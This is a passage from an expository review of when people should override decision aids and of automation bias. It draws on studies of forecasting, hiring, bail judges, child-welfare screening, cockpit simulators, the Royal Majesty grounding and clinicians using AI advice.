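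change in right answers = w − (n − w) = 2w − n

which is above zero only if the aid was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

The person in the worse example had some insight. The aid is wrong in 20% of cases, so 100 random overrides would have caught about 20 errors and lowered the total to 740. This person caught 35, which is much better than chance, but the overrides still lowered the total.

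The same arithmetic shows how strong a cue must be to justify an override. Suppose a nurse notices a warning sign that is present in 30% of the cases where the aid is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. The sign then appears in 60 of the 200 wrong cases and 80 of the 800 right ones, so overriding the aid every time it appears would lower the total from 800 to 780 right answers. Because the aid's right answers outnumber its errors by four to one, a sign must be more than four times as common among the errors to justify an override by itself. If the aid were right 95% of the time, the sign would have to be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but few hunches do. The nurse's sign may still be valuable if it is added to the formula alongside the other cues.

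These figures assume that all of the aid's predictions are equally reliable. If the aid states probabilities, a person needs much more contrary evidence to overrule a prediction made with 95% confidence than one made with 55%.

Unequal costs move the threshold away from one half. For changing a "no" to a "yes", it becomes

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should overrule "no sepsis" whenever the aid is wrong in more than 10% of such cases, but overrule an alarm only if more than 90% of such alarms are false. Suppose the doctor treats 100 patients whom the aid had cleared, and 15 turn out to have sepsis. Accuracy falls, because 85 of the overrides were wrong. But total harm also falls, because missing those 15 cases would have done as much harm as 135 false alarms, and the doctor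 caused only 85.

A doctor can also count the harm of missed cases twice. If the hospital has already set the alarm to go off at a 10% risk because misses are so harmful, most patients without an alarm have a risk below 10%. Extra caution about all of them would do more harm than good unless the doctor had information about particular patients that the model did not use.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

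Companies planning how much stock to make or order override statistical forecasts every week. A program forecasts sales of each product, and staff then raise or lower the figure. An adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast if it is less than twice the program's error. If the program forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120, any final forecast between 100 and 140 is more accurate than the program's.

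*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) draws on 66,068 forecasts from makers of drugs, food and household products, and from a retailer. Staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to agree the final figures, using information about promotions, customers, stock and the weather. The three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The table gives the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme values.

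| | Error of the formula | Error after adjustment | Adjustments in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29% | 40% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 41% | 29% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast helped in both groups, and raising it did harm. The measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a forecast that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent, while one that is too low cannot miss by more than 100%. Median errors are less sensitive to this. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error slightly, from 20% to 18%, so a minority of very bad adjustments probably caused most of the harm. At the retailer, upward adjustments raised even the median error, from 21% to 43%.

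The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), attributes the pattern to a general bias towards optimism. Poor timing is a less likely explanation, because if the staff had merely expected a rise in sales a month too early, their next adjustment should usually have been right. But after an adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments, and 43% of the upward ones, were also in the wrong direction.

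Large adjustments went in the right direction more often than small ones. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales exceeded the formula's figure 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues assume that staff make large changes only when they have information they trust, such as a planned promotion. Small changes may often be tinkering, and the retailer's small increases were right less often than chance.

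Part of the staff's success also came from correcting a poor formula. At the retailer, using the latest sales figure as the forecast was more accurate than the program or the staff. Its average error was 25% where staff had lowered the program's forecast and 28% where they had raised it. The company could have gained more from a better formula than from its meetings.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

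Hiring decisions are harder to score than forecast adjustments. Actual sales become known whatever the staff decide, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, therefore compared managers instead of individual decisions. They studied 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid for weeks of training, but the median worker left after 99 days, so length of stay was an important measure of a good hire.

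The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that adopted the test at different times and estimate that it lengthened the average stay in the job by about 25%. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and 445 of them made about 91,000 hires with the test available.

For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. They then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

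Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar pools of applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work, since more exceptions were not associated with higher output in the firms that measured output per hour.

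The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The comparison also concerns managers' overall habits, so it can't show that any particular exception was a mistake. Some exceptions may have rested on good information, but across these firms they did not make up for the others.

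### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for individual differences of this kind among judges. They analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them.

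A judge may override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient in general, so her overrides alone don't show how well she predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

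Some of those 83 would be people whom the judge had detained, so the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from the records of more lenient judges. Without any assumptions about these missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But several ways of making the estimates gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so its score left out information a person could use.

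The successful judges' advantage seems to have come from information that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The successful judges were not more experienced than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar records. The less successful judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

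Less successful judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The successful judges did not react this way.

These results are compatible with those from Dane County, where the bail score made more errors than the judge. The Dane County comparison included the effect of the score's cut-off, which led it to recommend cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect and compared only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detention for too many of them. A judge who is more lenient across the board can then improve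 on its decisions without being better at prediction.

Judges also have reasons to follow or reject advice that have little to do with prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges risk less blame when they follow a recommendation. Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' choices. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

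### Call workers who saw wrong scores

In the most encouraging field study, the aid was faulty and its users had the means to find out. Since August 2016, workers on the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send someone to investigate a report. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong data into some of the scores.

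De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to compare the score on the worker's screen with the score the system should have shown for 11,802 calls. Workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after it arrived, but they did not follow it blindly. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Calls that should have carried the mandatory mark led to an investigation about equally often whether the displayed score was high or low.

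The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the system marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. The supervisor rule may have discouraged them from closing such cases. There was little sign that they noticed overestimates below the highest scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They had heard the call themselves, and they could open the county's records, which often held the correct data. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who have always worked with the score would read the records as well without it.

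The study mainly compares the workers' decisions with the corrected score, so it does not show that they could beat a formula that was working properly. A second measure suggests that they chose well. Among the calls scored 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the decision to open a case is another official's judgement and does not show what later happened to the child.

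A fault in the data resembles Meehl's broken leg, because the worker can check a fact that the formula has missed. Language models differ from a formula in that the user can type the missing fact into the question. The user can still bring to the decision whatever they have noticed but can't put into words, or haven't thought to mention.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people also keep an advantage in truly new problems and in knowing when they are wrong. They cite a set of new puzzles, released in 2025, on which leading AI systems scored under 5% at release, but they add that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Kahneman and Klein would say that only people with real skill at the task can know when they are wrong, and most of the bail judges evidently lacked that skill.

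### Why people reject good advice

Bad overrides are a form of under-reliance, and one cause is seeing the model make mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and found that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

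This reaction is harmful wherever outcomes are uncertain, because even a very good aid will soon make a mistake. An aid that is right 80% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one error in its first five cases. Someone who is right 70% of the time and abandons the aid after that error will get about ten fewer answers right in every hundred later cases.

Other experiments found the opposite attitude. In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. In the weight experiment, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. National security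 professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and in Dietvorst's experiments, too, people who had not watched the model perform were much more willing to use it. The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both, and even Logg's participants moved their estimates less than halfway towards the algorithm's.

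The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on algorithm aversion uses forecasting tasks, where every method makes visible mistakes. Research on people who follow automation too readily has mostly used tasks such as monitoring a cockpit or making a diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer at the time.

A 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies and proposed a more general explanation. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and that the decision doesn't need to account for individual circumstances. They may therefore welcome it for detecting fraud but not for therapy. Preferring a person can still be a mistake, because many people think their own case needs individual attention when a formula would predict it better.

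Professionals can also reject advice in part, by giving it too little weight. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make the radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated them as an independent second opinion although both were based on the same image. If a radiologist and an AI system both respond to the same shadow on a lung, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than it seems. A general instruction to trust the AI more would reduce the underweighting but worsen the double counting.

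## How automation bias arises

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Radiologists who give an AI system's prediction too little weight make the opposite mistake, though they still look at the X-ray themselves. Automation bias usually builds up gradually. After an aid has been right many times, the person comes to trust it, gives more attention to other work, and eventually uses its output in place of the evidence. When the aid then makes one of its rare errors, the person misses it because they are no longer looking at anything that would reveal it.

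### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

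The cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver had come loose the day before, within an hour of departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores drift. The only signs of this were a few small letters on its screen and an alarm that lasted about a second. The autopilot used these positions to follow the planned route, so it did not correct for the wind and current, which pushed the ship sideways by an average of half a mile an hour.

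The officers regularly marked the ship's position on the chart, but they took it from the same GPS receiver, so it always lay on the planned route. A second receiver, which used radio signals from shore stations, was working, and comparing the two would have exposed the error. On the last evening an officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one, and mistook it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The officer on the next watch never saw the following buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. He also took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

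The investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated system. They also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment.

### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

A commission error means acting on an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The Royal Majesty's officers made an omission error when, with no lasting alarm to alert them, they failed to notice that the ship had lost its satellite signal. The officer who trusted the displayed position despite not seeing the expected buoy made a commission error.

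Complacency means reduced monitoring, such as the officers' failure to compare the two receivers. It does no harm while the aid is right, so it can go on for years before anyone notices. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), writing about hospitals, describe complacency as wrongly assuming that a system is running smoothly, and automation bias as deferring to the system instead of investigating. Complacency is harder to measure than errors. Researchers can count wrong answers, but to judge that someone monitored too little, they must first decide how often that person should have looked.

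People can make a commission error because they never look at other evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. Asking them afterwards is a poor way to find out which happened. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" signs they would have expected but that had not been there. For example, a pilot who shut down an engine after a false fire warning might sincerely recall other signs of a fire.

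### Two early experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

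After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants whose routine's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed, so they were able to spot them but did so less often when they had other work to do. Constant reliability seems to have mattered more than high reliability, since the comparison included routines that were consistently poor.

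The experiment did not show whether people with an aid monitor worse than people without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving only half of their participants an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

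The aid announced these events and recommended which button to press. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students in the aided group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students should have known to trust a gauge over the aid when the two disagreed.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. The figures for the six wrong instructions follow from the others in the report.

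| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave each of them six wrong instructions, and they followed 65% of these, although a gauge or map on the same screen showed the correct information. Only one student followed none, and 46% followed five or six.

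The students without the aid did better only on the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students got five more right, because the aid gained them about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. Their total of 88.7 is almost the same as the 88 they would have scored by following the aid every time. The aid therefore produced augmentation, but hardly any synergy. The summary of the published paper nevertheless emphasises that the unaided students did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid would have done net harm if it had been wrong more often, or if one missed event had mattered more than several caught ones, as it can in a real aircraft.

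In a follow-up with 144 students, half the crews had one member and half had two, and Skitka found no significant difference between them in either kind of error. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments, so this was another case of competing work. Skitka had also expected that people might make less effort in a group, as earlier research on shared tasks had found.

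### The attention account and the trust account

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such findings by people's limited attention. When several tasks compete for it, people take it away from the one that seems to need it least. Each period without a visible failure makes it seem safer to check less often, which Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness. People can also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from the same loss of attention.

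Janhonen and colleagues conclude that experts are no better protected from automation bias than amateurs, because experts who work with a good aid get just as used to not checking it. Studies of professionals give conflicting results on how much experience protects them.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain reliance through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Few users can fully understand a complex system or foresee every situation that may arise, so Lee and See argue that users rely on trust to decide whether to depend on it. People base that trust on the system's past performance and on what they know of how it works and what its designers built it to do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, and too little leads to under-reliance,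 which they call disuse.

Lee and See accept that workload and other circumstances affect whether people act on their trust, and Parasuraman and Manzey accept that trust makes complacency more likely. But Lee and See see the central problem as a mistaken attitude towards the system, while Parasuraman and Manzey hold that someone who knows exactly how often the aid fails can still miss a failure because they are attending to other work.

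The 1993 experiment supports the attention account on this point. If misplaced trust were enough to make people miss failures, participants using automation of constant reliability should have missed them even when they had nothing else to do. The benefit of varying the reliability is harder to interpret, because frequent periods of poor performance may have lowered participants' trust or may have just kept them checking the automation.

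The 1999 experiment raises difficulties for both accounts. On average, the aided students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time; the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so an inflated belief in its reliability cannot explain their behaviour. They also found the experiment just as difficult as the students without an aid did, and steered no better, so any attention the aid freed did not improve their steering.

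Differences between the students suggest that trust still played some part. Those who believed the aid made them more accurate, or who felt they could leave responsibility to it, made more errors of both kinds. The correlations with commission errors were about 0.6. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although the discussion in Skitka's report describes the opposite relation. The students gave these opinions in a questionnaire after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

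### Is too much trust the whole cause?

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, in fields such as medicine, defence and finance. They concluded that trust is one of the main causes of automation bias but does not fully explain it.

In a study of 223 dermatologists, trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how far they relied on an AI system. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, but 24% is low if trust is the only cause. The kind of trust also matters. In a financial game with 319 players, people followed the advice more if they trusted it in that particular situation, but less if they were more trusting by disposition.

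People's trust in an aid does not always match how they use it. In a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI system, but relied on it anyway. By contrast, in a 2020 experiment with 40 people by Sato and colleagues, participants who faced a higher risk trusted an alarm system more, especially under a heavy workload, but still monitored it effectively.

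Other experiments changed reliance by changing the conditions of work. People with less time for a final decision moved closer to the AI system's suggestion. In a task about a defendant's guilt, people who saw the system's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Difficult decisions and complicated explanations also increased over-reliance, apparently by requiring more mental effort. These conditions might also have increased trust, but time pressure and hard decisions leave people less able to check the aid, however much they trust it.

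Romeo and Conti also discuss how difficult the aid's output is to verify. In a hiring study with 93 participants, those who checked the AI system's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked less when the system condensed its assessment into one overall score. An earlier review, by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, and linked it to the mental effort of verification. The 1993 result, where complacency disappeared once monitoring was the only task, may therefore apply mainly when checking is as quick as glancing at a gauge. A doctor who has to read a patient's whole record to check one recommendation may be overloaded even without a second task.

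Trust in one system can also carry over to another. In a 2024 study that Romeo and Conti cite, participants applied what they had learned from one AI teammate to later ones, which people seldom do with human colleagues. Misplaced trust does seem to be the main problem in such cases. For example, someone whose translation program has worked well for years may expect too much of a medical chatbot, even though the program's record has nothing to do with medicine.

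Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one of them, Dutch participants judging whether to renew teachers' contracts were more likely to follow a low score when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background. The other two also found that people mostly accepted advice that matched their own views. Romeo and Conti reply that this does not explain why people sometimes rely on wrong advice that they have criticised. The two explanations are compatible, since a person may check surprising advice but accept without checking advice that confirms what they already think.

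The review doesn't establish how much each cause contributes, because it summarises very different experiments without combining their results statistically and treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing. The most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with wrong advice, which also counts mistakes that people would have made without the aid. Still, the experiments on time, order and difficulty show that thinking too highly of an aid is not the only reason people over-rely on it.

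### When checking is not worth the time

Checking takes time, so some failures to check are sensible. Let e be the share of the aid's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a check would catch, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of a check. The average net gain from checking one case is

e × d × L − c

Suppose an aid errs in 1% of cases. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 70% of errors, and an uncaught error is as bad as losing 60 minutes. A check then saves 0.01 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.42 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes it takes. At an error rate of 5%, it saves 2.1 minutes, slightly more than it takes. The break-even error rate is about 4.8%.

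Someone who never checks the aid with the 1% error rate will accept all of its errors but still use their time well. A 100% rate of over-reliance can therefore be reasonable, as Guo and colleagues' objection to case-by-case measures implies.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the user's estimate of the error rate is out of date. Suppose the mix of cases changes and the aid now errs 10% of the time, making 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Checking every case would take 2,000 minutes and catch 70 of the errors, which saves 4,200 minutes. A user who still believes the rate is 1% does not check, and loses 2,200 minutes compared with someone who does.

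A user who does not check may also take a long time to discover the change, because they learn of an error only if its consequences come to light. A short run of successes is weak evidence that an aid is reliable, since an aid that is wrong 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. Even careful users need many cases to judge whether checking is worthwhile. If the error rate were exactly at the break-even point, a check would find an error about once in 30 cases, and the chance of finding none in 89 checks would be just under 5%. A user would therefore need to check for about three hours without finding an error before safely concluding that checking was a waste of time.

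An old estimate of an aid's error rate can also be too high. If a supplier improves the aid and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a user who keeps checking every case wastes about 1.6 minutes per case.

The calculation also changes when other people lose time because of an error. Suppose an uncaught error still wastes 60 minutes in total, but the user loses only 10 of them and a patient or customer loses the rest. The table shows the average time saved by one 2-minute check.

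| Aid's error rate | Saving for everyone (minutes) | Saving for the user (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 2.1 |

Checking is worthwhile overall once the error rate reaches about 5%, but a user who counts only their own losses has no reason to check until it reaches about 29%. Between those rates, it is rational for the user not to check, even though this harms everyone else.

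Telling people they are responsible may not make them check. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, performance did not change significantly. Emphasising responsibility had no significant effect in the hiring study either. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

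Sharing the work also weakens each person's reason to check. At an error rate of 5%, a single user gains slightly from checking. If a colleague checks every case and catches 70% of the errors, a second, independent check saves only 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.63 minutes, which is much less time than the check takes. If both people assume the other is checking, neither does. This is one possible reason the second crew member in Skitka's follow-up made no difference.

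The argument does not excuse every failure to check. The students in the 1999 experiment believed that almost one instruction in five was wrong, and they could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen. Checking would therefore have been worthwhile if mistakes had mattered much to them. But they were taking part for course credit, and pressing a wrong button had almost no consequences for them. Their behaviour may therefore exaggerate how little people check when lives depend on it.

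The officers of the Royal Majesty checked the ship's position, but they used the receiver that had failed, so their check could catch almost no errors. Comparing it with the ship's other receiver would have taken about a minute. If a minute of an officer's time costs $1, that comparison is worth making as long as it prevents more than one $7 million grounding in every seven million tries. The officers may have thought a failure too unlikely to bother checking for, but any confidence they had in the receiver came from voyages with a working antenna. They could not have learned from those voyages how far wrong the receiver could be once the antenna cable had come loose.

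## How far professionals follow wrong advice

The flight-simulator experiments mostly tested students on an unfamiliar task. Professionals know their work better, have more to lose from a mistake and often have information the aid lacks. Most research on whether they still follow wrong advice comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a confirmed diagnosis.

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, with a focus on health care. Most studies of clinical aids found that the aids improved performance overall. But when the advice was wrong, clinicians with an aid were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians without one. For example, if unaided clinicians got 20% of such cases wrong, aided clinicians would get about 25% wrong. Some studies recorded judgements both before and after the advice, and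 in these, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a 2004 study by Frank Bogun and colleagues of heart tracings (ECGs) that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The label was wrong for 382 patients. Doctors accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of these cases, and 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs. These errors arose in ordinary practice, so they are good evidence that doctors follow wrong advice outside experiments too. But the study can't show how many of the tracings the doctors would have misread without the computer.

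### Wrong advice about medical images

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating for each one and believed that it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, to build confidence in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

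| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so each difference also includes the help that correct suggestions gave.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI system failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the system. These misses were omission errors. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong.

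Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2023, with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without an aid, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

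Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the overlay highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the clinicians should have had reason to doubt the model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than it fell without the overlay. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

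### A language model with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would do better. Their trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to word questions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

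Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups of 22. One group had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT's recommendations.

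Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

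These averages cover all six patients, although only three had faulty advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the reasoning score for the patients with faulty advice fell by about 28 points. If the errors also had no effect on the 30% of doctors who did not consult ChatGPT, that score fell by about 40 points among those who did. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a doctor who noticed one error may have stopped trusting the good advice too, which would have lowered the scores for the other three patients.

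The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Suppose a doctor would score 70% alone on one of the affected patients, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. The trial would record a fall of 28 points, but 15 of those would come from losing good advice and only 13 from following bad advice. The researchers attribute the whole difference to automation bias, which the design doesn't support.

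The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated three weeks before the trial began, so the researchers had planned their analysis before they had any results. They assigned doctors to groups at random, and the scorers did not know which group each doctor was in. But the trial had only 44 doctors, the patients were fictional, and the results first appeared as a preprint. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

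Doctors may also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice when the answer is uncertain.

### Doctors who answered first

Results look very different when doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies with about 15,000 decisions. It reports 330 clinicians, but the four groups it describes add up to 314. In every study, the clinicians recorded an answer, saw the aid's answer and then made a final decision.

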